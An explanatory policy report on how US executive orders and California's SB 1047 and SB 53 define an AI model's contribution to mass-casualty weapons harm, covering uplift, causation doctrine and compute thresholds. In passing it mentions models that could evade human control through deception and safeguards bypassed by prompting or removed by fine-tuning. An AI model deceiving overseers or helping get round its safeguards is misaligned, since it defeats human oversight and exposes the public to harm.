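# How Laws Define AI's Contribution to Mass-Casualty Harm

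## What a legal definition of AI's contribution has to settle

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules for developers of the most capable AI models. One of their main worries is that someone will use a model to help carry out an attack that kills many people, particularly with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. In the attacks they have in mind, a person builds and uses the weapon and the model only helps, so the rules have to define how much help, and what kind, requires the developer to take precautions or makes it liable for the damage.

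AI's contribution to an attack is hard to define in law because an attack has many causes. The attacker needs a motive, knowledge, money, materials, somewhere to work and a lot of luck. A model may have supplied some of the knowledge, but so may a textbook, a search engine or a university teacher, and few people would hold the textbook's publisher responsible. A definition that includes every contribution would cover nearly every general-purpose model, since all of them can explain basic science. But if the law counts only contributions the attack could not have happened without, it may cover no model, because a determined person might have found another source.

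### Uplift

A model's contribution is usually called uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it. Evaluators cannot measure uplift from the model's answers alone, because it is a difference between two situations. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, treat it as a question of whether a model materially increases a non-expert's ability relative to public tools alone. Evaluators disagree about who is a non-expert and which tools belong in the comparison.

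Researchers also disagree about what ability means. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* found that novices with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes this kind of gain in knowledge from a gain in what an unskilled person can do with their hands. In that pilot study, researchers set a common laboratory task for people with no laboratory experience, giving some the internet alone and others an AI system as well. The distinction matters if making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually acquire over years of practice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier and that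 current models already raise the risk. Legislators have had to write their definitions while this dispute remains unresolved.

### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a person with some scientific training, perhaps a degree in a related subject, but no experience with weapons plans an attack and asks a model for help. The model gathers facts from many published sources and puts them in order. When the user describes a failed attempt, the model finds and corrects the mistake. Without the model, the user might have taken much longer to succeed or might have given up. The attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 40.

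Most people would feel that the model contributed something, but whether it contributed in the legal sense depends on how the applicable law settles a few questions.

### What a definition has to specify

- What harm counts, and how large must it be? SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Other texts set other numbers.
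- Which verb links the model to the harm? Candidates include "provide", "enable", "contribute" and "cause", and drafters often add an adverb such as "materially".
- What is the baseline, meaning the situation without the model? It could be the whole internet, the internet and other software, or only what this user would really have found. Some laws contain a public-information exclusion, a clause that leaves out harm or risk from information available without the model.
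- Who is the reference actor, the kind of person whose abilities serve as the measure? Help that is worthless to an expert may transform what a beginner can do.
- Who answers for a model that somebody else has changed? A second company can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data of its own choosing, and anyone can modify an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.
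- Does the developer's duty begin before any harm, or does the law apply only afterwards?

Choosing a verb for AI's contribution is difficult because a word like "enable" can cover too much. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. The model plainly enabled the theft, but Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply for having released it. A definition that required only enabling would cover good teaching, so drafters add further conditions.

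A legal definition also has to settle what AI's help is compared with. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on one laboratory trial, objects that the experimenters barred participants from posting in forums and using communication tools, which real attackers can do. It proposes giving both groups every realistic tool and letting only one of them use a language model. It adds that experts differ so much from one another that the fairest test may be to compare each expert's work with and without the model. A statute that says "compared with publicly available information" leaves whoever applies it to decide which other tools to allow and whether to compare groups or individuals.

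What has to be judged depends on whether the law applies before or after harm. Under an advance assessment duty, a developer judges what its model could do in the hands of hypothetical users. Under liability after harm, a court looks at one attacker, one set of conversations and the sources that attacker could actually have used. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, moved partway from the first approach to the second as it went through the legislature. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a late amendment allowed the state's attorney general to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Ramakrishnan, though a defender of ordinary negligence law, argues that liability after harm is not enough on its own. The prospect of being sued discourages a company from investigating and disclosing its own model's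 dangers, and damages cannot deter a harm so large that the company would go bankrupt long before paying them in full.

### The vocabulary of causation

Courts have long dealt with harms that have several causes, and the drafters of AI laws borrowed many of the courts' terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers in the English-speaking world usually ask first whether the act made a difference to what happened (cause in fact), and then whether the connection is close enough to hold the actor responsible (proximate cause).

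The standard test for cause in fact is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, a woman's alarm clock fails, so she sets out late and is hit by a car at a crossing she would otherwise have passed an hour earlier. This example is adapted from *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), one of the Judicial Council of California's model jury instructions for civil cases. The clock's failure is a but-for cause of her injury even though nobody did anything wrong, so but-for causation alone is not a reason to blame anyone.

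The same instruction defines a substantial factor, which is California's general test of causation. A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. California's Supreme Court has required only a contribution that is "more than negligible or theoretical", so even a very minor force can qualify if it helped cause the harm. But if a crash was so violent that it would have broken the driver's ankle in any car, a safety defect in her car was not a substantial factor in the injury.

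The but-for test has a known gap when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm. If two campers leave their fires burning and the fires merge and destroy a cabin, when either alone would have destroyed it, each camper can truthfully say the cabin would have burned anyway. Courts do not accept that excuse. They generally also reject it when one sufficient cause acts first and forestalls another. In the test case, the developer's natural defence is that the user could have found everything in libraries. This is a but-for argument, and a strong one if the user would certainly have gone to the libraries and succeeded. But the user got the information from the model instead. A public-information exclusion can settle by rule whether the defence succeeds, so that the parties do not have to argue it in court.

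Foreseeability is part of proximate cause. A shopkeeper who leaves oil on the floor can foresee that a customer will slip, without knowing which customer or when. In criminal cases, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* (2006) directs juries to consider what a reasonable person would know is likely "if nothing unusual intervenes". AI gives defendants a new way to argue that a harm was unforeseeable, since it is often hard to trace how a model's training led to a particular answer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries by autonomous AI agents, argues that courts should not treat a harm as unforeseeable merely because the exact path to it was novel or complex.

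An attack also involves an intervening criminal act, a crime that someone else commits after the defendant's conduct. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019), a taxi driver had left his cab unlocked, with the key in the ignition, in an area with significant crime. Two teenagers stole it, and one of them drove onto a pavement and badly injured a pedestrian. The jury found that the driver's negligence was a proximate cause of her injuries, but also that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created. The court held that these answers were inconsistent and ordered a new trial. It applied the rule that another person's reckless or intentional crime does not excuse a negligent defendant if the negligence made that type of harm likely.

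California's rule is similar. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who relies on a later crime as a defense has to prove, among other things, that they neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act. An AI developer would find this hard to prove for crimes involving weapons because, as Ramakrishnan observes, severe misuse is among the main risks that developers have publicly pledged to reduce.

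"Material" is the least settled word of the group, and several AI statutes use it without defining it. In ordinary speech it means large enough to matter. A friend who gives $5 towards a $5,000 car has contributed to the purchase, but hardly materially, while one who pays half has made a material contribution. Most disputes would be about amounts in between, such as $400. The nearest guidance is the California court's phrase about substantial factors. A judge who borrowed it would set a low bar, but could just as well reason that the legislature added "materially" to raise the bar. SB 53 uses the idea twice, requiring a developer to consider a material risk that its model will materially contribute to the harm.

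Reasonable care means doing what a reasonably careful person would do in the same situation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) applies this standard to drivers, who must watch for pedestrians and other vehicles and control their speed. A driver who does all this and still hits someone has caused an injury but was not negligent, because the standard concerns conduct, not causation. According to a 2024 article in Lawfare, AI developers already owe this care under ordinary law to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never used the model. A statute can specify what reasonable care involves or set a stricter standard.

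### Training compute

A statute also has to identify the models it covers. Most of the AI laws do this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper by the law firm Cravath, lists the alternatives: capability test scores, revenue, number of users, types of use and number of model parameters.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out the case for using compute as a threshold. Empirical patterns called scaling laws show that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Developers can measure compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and outsiders can verify the figure. The 2023 US executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes large-scale risk above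 10^25, a tenth of that. SB 53 uses the executive order's threshold and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications.

Compute does not measure uplift, and defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that it does. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* presents compute as a filter for choosing which models to test. It argues that without such a filter, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger, and the cost would ruin many startups.

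A compute threshold may still miss models it was meant to cover. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that developers pay for compute, so they have a reason to get the same result with less of it regardless of the law. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that the compute used in a later stage of training, which teaches models to reason, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the initial stage. If the later stage yields more ability per operation, a future model could stay well under a threshold and still exceed the abilities the threshold was meant to catch. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations could give the user in the test case the same help, and its developer would have no obligations under a law that starts at that number, though ordinary negligence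 law would still apply.

### Changing one word

Suppose the model is large enough for the law to cover it. The table varies one part of the definition at a time. The facts are those of the test case, except that the last two rows each change one fact, given in the right-hand column. The wordings are simplified and don't come from any particular statute.

| Part of the definition | The case probably counts if the law refers to | The case probably does not count if the law refers to |
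|---|---|---|
| Harm | more than 50 people killed or injured | more than 50 people killed |
| Verb | a model that contributes to an attack | a model that enables an attack, since the user might have succeeded alone |
| Baseline | what the user could have worked out without the model | facts that nobody had published |
| Reference actor | a person without weapons expertise | a person without scientific training |
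| Changed models | the developer's model and versions that others make from it | the model as released, if a third party had removed its safeguards |
| Timing | help that a model could give | help that led to an attack, if the police had stopped the user in time |

A definition's conditions must usually all be met, so one narrow word can exclude the case from an otherwise broad law. The baseline needs the most care here. The facts were all public, but their arrangement and the correction of this user's mistake were not. If a law excludes public "information", a court must decide whether the arrangement and the correction count as information. California has already changed the verb once. SB 1047 applied to models that "materially enabled" a harm, while SB 53 applies to those that "materially contribute" to one, and neither text defines its phrase.

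## The 2023 US executive order on dual-use foundation models

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. Section 3(k) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

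### The definition

A model had to meet five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data and does not need people to label examples.
- It has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to the country's security, economy, or public health and safety.

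A typical large language model met the first four conditions, so the fifth had to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose a serious risk. It could help non-experts with CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception. The examples follow the words "such as", so a model that posed another serious risk could also qualify.

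The weapons example concerns a model that helps non-experts design, make, obtain or use a CBRN weapon by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry". This describes uplift and doesn't require an attack. The order sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. In the test case, the 30 deaths would matter only as evidence of what the model could do.

Help at one of the four stages seems to be enough, because the order joins them with "or". A model could then qualify by helping with design alone, even if its users could never make what they had designed. But design may not be the hard part. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report the order commissioned from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that someone must still physically produce the agent, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. An official who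 considers the whole route to a weapon might therefore decide that help with design hardly lowers the barrier, while one who considers each stage separately might decide that it lowers the barrier a lot.

"Substantially" is just as open to interpretation. The order sets no baseline, so it is unclear whether the barrier must be lower than it was with a search engine or lower than it was with no tools. It also does not exclude publicly available information. The model in the test case arranged published facts and corrected a mistake. If that saved the user a year, many people would call the help substantial, but an official could reply that a determined graduate would have succeeded anyway. The order does not define "non-expert" either, so the user's science degree might or might not rule them out.

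"Serious" is ambiguous in another way, because a risk can be serious when harm is likely or when it would be enormous. One model might add a tiny chance of an attack that kills a million people, while another might make a small attack fairly likely. The order does not specify whether both pose a serious risk or how to compare them.

Under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model still met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. This rule makes sense because, as NTIA explains, users can sometimes bypass a closed model's safeguards through prompting, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them by fine-tuning. The definition therefore depended on what a model could do without its safeguards. A developer with excellent safeguards had the same status as one with none, although the first would have more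 to tell the government about its precautions.

### What the definition triggered

The order's main consequence for developers of dual-use foundation models was a duty to report. The legal basis for this duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry to check that it can supply the national defense. The order did not forbid anyone to release such a model, and it created no liability for attacks.

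Section 4.2(a) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to develop them. The companies had to report their training activities, how they protected those activities, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they kept the weights secure. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

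The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, one of which was lowering the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". Unlike section 3(k), this wording leaves out "substantially", so a company could not withhold a result because the uplift looked small. It also replaces non-experts with non-state actors, who may be highly expert, and covers only biological weapons. The clause had a gap, because a company that had run no such tests had no results to send.

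### Why compute decided who reported

Companies could not have used the fifth condition to determine in advance whether they had to report. A company that only intends to train a model has nothing to test, and one that has finished training could argue that its model lowers the barrier but not substantially. Commerce would then have had to settle a scientific dispute before it could request any information.

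The order avoided this by telling Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and by supplying interim ones. Until Commerce acted, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

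The lower biological threshold could cover biological design tools, which the definition in section 3(k) probably could not. These models help researchers understand and design biological processes. NTIA thought that their misuse could create new information, whereas language models mostly passed on information that was already widely available. The tools fit the definition badly because biological sequences are not obviously "broad data", the tools have specialized uses, and in 2024 tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear. The interim threshold covered "any model" above the figure, so a specialized tool above it had to be reported even if it did not meet several parts of the definition.

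In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal repeats the order's capability-based definition of a dual-use foundation model almost word for word, but uses compute to determine who must report. A company would have to notify the bureau if it carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The bureau would then send questions about any of the company's models that met the definition, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

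Under the proposed rule, companies would report quarterly. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. It had already questioned some developers in a mandatory survey in January 2024. The proposed rule did not apply the lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences because the bureau left those models to a separate survey.

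The bureau justified most of the rule by the defense industry's needs. It reasoned that military manufacturers would want to build these models into their products, so the government had to know who was making the models and whether they were reliable and secure. It mentioned weapons development by foreign adversaries or non-state actors last. This emphasis followed from the rule's legal basis, because a government that relies on the Defense Production Act has to connect its questions to the act's purpose of supplying the national defense.

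### Marginal risk

The order also called for advice on open-weight models. NTIA received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It based its analysis on marginal risk, the additional risk from making weights widely available. The agency's definition of marginal risk requires three comparisons, all different from the single one used for uplift, and a risk has to pass all three.

Suppose a developer plans to release the weights of a model that can explain a dangerous procedure. The risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition. The new model must also add risk beyond that of the open-weight models people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall those.

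These comparisons supply the baseline that section 3(k) lacks, but NTIA used them for the narrower purpose of deciding whether the government should restrict open weights. Such a restriction does little good if the same help is available elsewhere. The last comparison has a weakness when models improve in small steps. Ten successive releases might each add very little to the one before, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

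On CBRN weapons, NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" beyond what people could find online. If that was right, and if the internet is the correct baseline, no model in July 2024 met the weapons example in section 3(k). Yet in the same report, NTIA calls Mixtral 8x7b, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, a dual-use foundation model. The two statements are compatible, because a model could qualify through its cyber abilities or what it might do after modification. But NTIA makes no such argument for Mixtral, and it uses "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms.

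In practice, NTIA relied heavily on model size. It treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition, but acknowledged that many of them were highly capable. Better designs and training methods can let a small model match an older, larger one, so a parameter cut-off becomes less accurate over time. NTIA wanted the discussion to include capable biological design tools of any size.

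The report concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. It also recognized a problem with waiting for evidence, since proof of a dangerous capability might arrive only after a developer had released the model.

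The 2024 finding on uplift is a poor guide to current models. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, models now outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks. This makes it harder to assume that models only repeat what a search engine would find, though it doesn't measure what a non-expert can achieve with a model's help. The institute put the lag between closed and open models at four to eight months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a later estimate by the institute of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. A government that waited for a closed model to show a dangerous ability would have about half a year to act before an open model had it too.

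### Later federal texts

In December 2024, while the order was still in force, five senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a stricter law, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to FedScoop (2024), the office would have written a "take-home test" for developers to check their own systems for "extreme risks". The sponsors' announcement, Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, identifies these as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from future models. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill would also have prohibited the deployment of risky models. A worrying test result could therefore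 have kept a model off the market, whereas under the executive order it led only to a report. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. A second order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Commerce had not finalized its reporting rule. NIST had published two drafts of voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, the second only days before the revocation. The figure of 10^26 operations outlasted the order's definition of these models because SB 53 adopted it. A January 2025 export rule on model weights also used the figure.

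The next federal definition came in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It introduces the term "covered frontier model" but does not describe such a model, give a compute figure or mention CBRN weapons. Instead, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order provides that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

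The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the system voluntary "in name only". The administration's other conduct gives this claim some support, since it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

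The administration finished the details of the system in August 2026 but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed at the White House, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the questions the public could not answer. Help with biological weapons might count as a national security risk, but a developer cannot confirm that from any published text. If the Axios account is accurate, an open-weight model would be outside the system even if it gave a novice a great deal of help, whereas the 2023 definition made no exception for open weights.

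## California's vetoed SB 1047

While the 2023 executive order was still in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against mass-casualty harm and let the state sue those that did not, a far stronger consequence than any in the order. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and both houses passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no court interpreted it.

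The bill applied to "covered models", which were mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

### Critical harm in the final text

Most of the developer's duties depended on the term "critical harm". In the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), this means any of four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a version made from one:

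- The creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties".
- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model must conduct the attacks or provide "precise instructions" for them.
- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight. A human who did the same thing would have to be guilty of a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or of soliciting or aiding one.
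- Other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The bill gives no number for mass casualties. In the test case, the attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 40. "Casualties" normally includes the injured, so a court would probably have accepted 70 as mass casualties, but its decision on 15 would be hard to predict. The missing number matters mainly after an attack, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot predict whether a future attack would injure 40 people or 60.

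The weapons clause also has no alternative threshold in dollars. If someone contaminated a city centre with radioactive material and the cleanup cost $2 billion, but nobody was badly hurt, the harm would fall outside this clause. It would probably still be a critical harm under the catch-all, because $500 million of damage is severe enough under two other clauses. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wanted legislators to add property damage to the weapons clause and drop the $500 million figure from the others. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the institute thought developers would find it extremely hard to tell in preliminary testing whether damage would reach that sum.

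The weapons clause covers more kinds of help than the cyberattack clause, which requires the model to give precise instructions for an attack. A model that only explained how power grids work would not meet that requirement. Under the weapons clause, any kind of help could count if it materially enabled the harm, including arranging facts and correcting a mistake, as in the test case.

The bill applies the same causal test to the developer as to the model. It excludes harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. Two more exclusions concern publicly accessible information and models combined with other software. The software exclusion applies only if the model did not "materially contribute" to the other software's ability to do harm. SB 53 later adopted this phrase, which plays a minor role in SB 1047.

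### How the wording changed

As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) used a different test. It defined a "hazardous capability" and used "critical harm" only as a name for the harms listed in that definition. The table shows how the central definition changed during 2024.

| Version | What the definition covered | Comparison with a world without the model |
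|---|---|---|
| February 7 | a model's capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm | the harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" |
| June 5 | the same | the same, except that covered models exempted as safe now belonged to the baseline |
| June 20 | harms "caused or enabled" by a covered model | none, apart from an exclusion for publicly accessible information |
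| Final | harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model | none in the main definition, and a narrower exclusion for public information |

The February test described uplift, because it required the harm to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. This baseline was unusual because it included smaller AI models, which were not covered, as well as books and search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (June 2024) put the compute threshold at roughly ten times what any existing model had used. A developer would therefore have had to assess how much easier an attack was with its new model than with GPT-4 and every other model then available.

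Under a literal reading, SB 1047's baseline excluded rival covered models, so a developer could not have argued that its model added nothing on the grounds that a competitor's equally large model gave the same help. NTIA's marginal-risk test, published that July, leaves some room for this argument.

The bill's February text did not specify for whom a procedure had to be significantly more difficult without the model. The same procedure can be significantly more difficult for a beginner without the model but no more difficult for an expert.

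Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If it could, it was exempt from most of the bill's duties. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff answered that a developer that could not rule out the capability could still train the model if it put safeguards in place first. The staff expected most developers to end up doing this.

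### What the June amendment gained and lost

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe, and cut the comparison from the main definition. Its staff objected that the comparison was too broad an excuse. If an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, they argued, its maker might escape the bill because the maker could just as easily have stabbed people with a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors explained that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee added an exclusion for such information instead. The staff called this "imperfect", and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

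The amendment closed a gap, since a human's ability to do the same damage is a poor defence when a model does it itself. The new definition also added the word "caused", which fits a model acting alone better than "used to enable" does.

The amendment made the bill harder to apply to weapons, where a person carries out the attack and the model only helps. Evaluators could have applied the February wording with an ordinary uplift trial in which only one group had a covered model. The final wording does not specify what they should measure. It provides a baseline only for information, through the exclusion, and not for other kinds of help. If a model spends several days writing and running software for its user, the bill does not specify whether to compare this with what the user could have done alone, with a hired programmer or with a weaker model.

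The amendment also required developers to judge the risk that a critical harm would occur, rather than what the model was capable of. The February definition had counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it. The risk of a critical harm also depends on who uses the model and how well its safeguards work, and the final bill expressly allowed the tests to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Good safeguards could therefore have improved a developer's position under SB 1047, but not under the executive order's definition.

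### What "materially" added

Legislators later changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" without defining either word. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi, who supported the bill, took "materially enable" to mean a significant contribution that was "counterfactually important to the outcome". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, also by supporters, predicted that judges would ask whether the developer's act was a but-for cause of the harm.

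If judges had taken this advice, the final bill would have been narrower than the February text in an important respect. Suppose the user in the test case would have succeeded without any covered model, but only after three more years of work. The February definition covers the model because the attack would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. But on the but-for reading, the model did not materially enable the harm, because the user could have caused it anyway.

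Judges could also have read "materially" broadly. Three years of saved work would easily count as a substantial factor under California's general test of causation, and the bill told courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The bill also used the word inconsistently. Developers would have had to test for an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, but the ban on release used "cause or materially enable". The difference probably has no effect, since the definition of critical harm already contains "materially", but a careful company would still have needed legal advice about it.

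### What the definition controlled

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have had to include a testing procedure for that risk. The bill would have required the developer to publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor.

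Before releasing the model or using it for anything besides training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make any harm traceable to the model.

The bill also banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". Early versions directed developers to "refrain" from such a release. The Assembly committee's staff thought this might only require companies to try their best, so they made it a prohibition. Their version referred to a risk that the model "can" cause or enable the harm, and the final bill changed this to "will". The difference is considerable because a very capable model might be able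 to help with an attack even when the chance that anyone will use it that way is tiny.

No version of the bill defined "unreasonable risk." If a release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that killed 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1. A developer might think this risk reasonable for a product that helps millions of people, but many of those people would probably disagree.

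### The Attorney General's power to sue

The Attorney General was to enforce the bill, and the conditions for a lawsuit changed late in the process. On July 23, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected that the state could sue for large penalties even when no harm had occurred, and argued that AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions worked. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and be liable if a defect in the protocol "materially contributed" to a catastrophe. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm only against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

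Legislators adopted part of this plan. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a developer for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

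Unlike the definition of critical harm, these conditions would have allowed a penalty for a single death, but only if the violation caused it. The phrase "materially enabled" does not appear in this clause. In the test case, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer broke a rule, for example by skipping its tests, and that the violation caused the deaths. If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and the user had still found a way around them, the developer would not have committed a violation.

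Brookings's description of the limit on lawsuits is roughly right for penalties, but the bill put no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. In a second letter, to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, thought courts would seldom grant them. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts issue injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

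The August amendments also changed the developer's duty from providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to taking "reasonable care". In judging this, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar developers. This was close to what Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic had also asked legislators to delete the catch-all harm, which it called vague, but they kept it. In August, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

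### The case against the bill

Opponents could argue that developers had no way to know what the bill required. Before release, a developer had to prevent harms of "comparable severity" to those on a list that included "mass casualties", for which the bill gave no number. It also had to judge whether its model might "materially enable" such harms by users it had never met, and even the bill's supporters explained that phrase in their own words. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who were broadly sympathetic, had warned in April that the duties were "arguably overly vague" and relied too often on the word "reasonable". After the August amendments, a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

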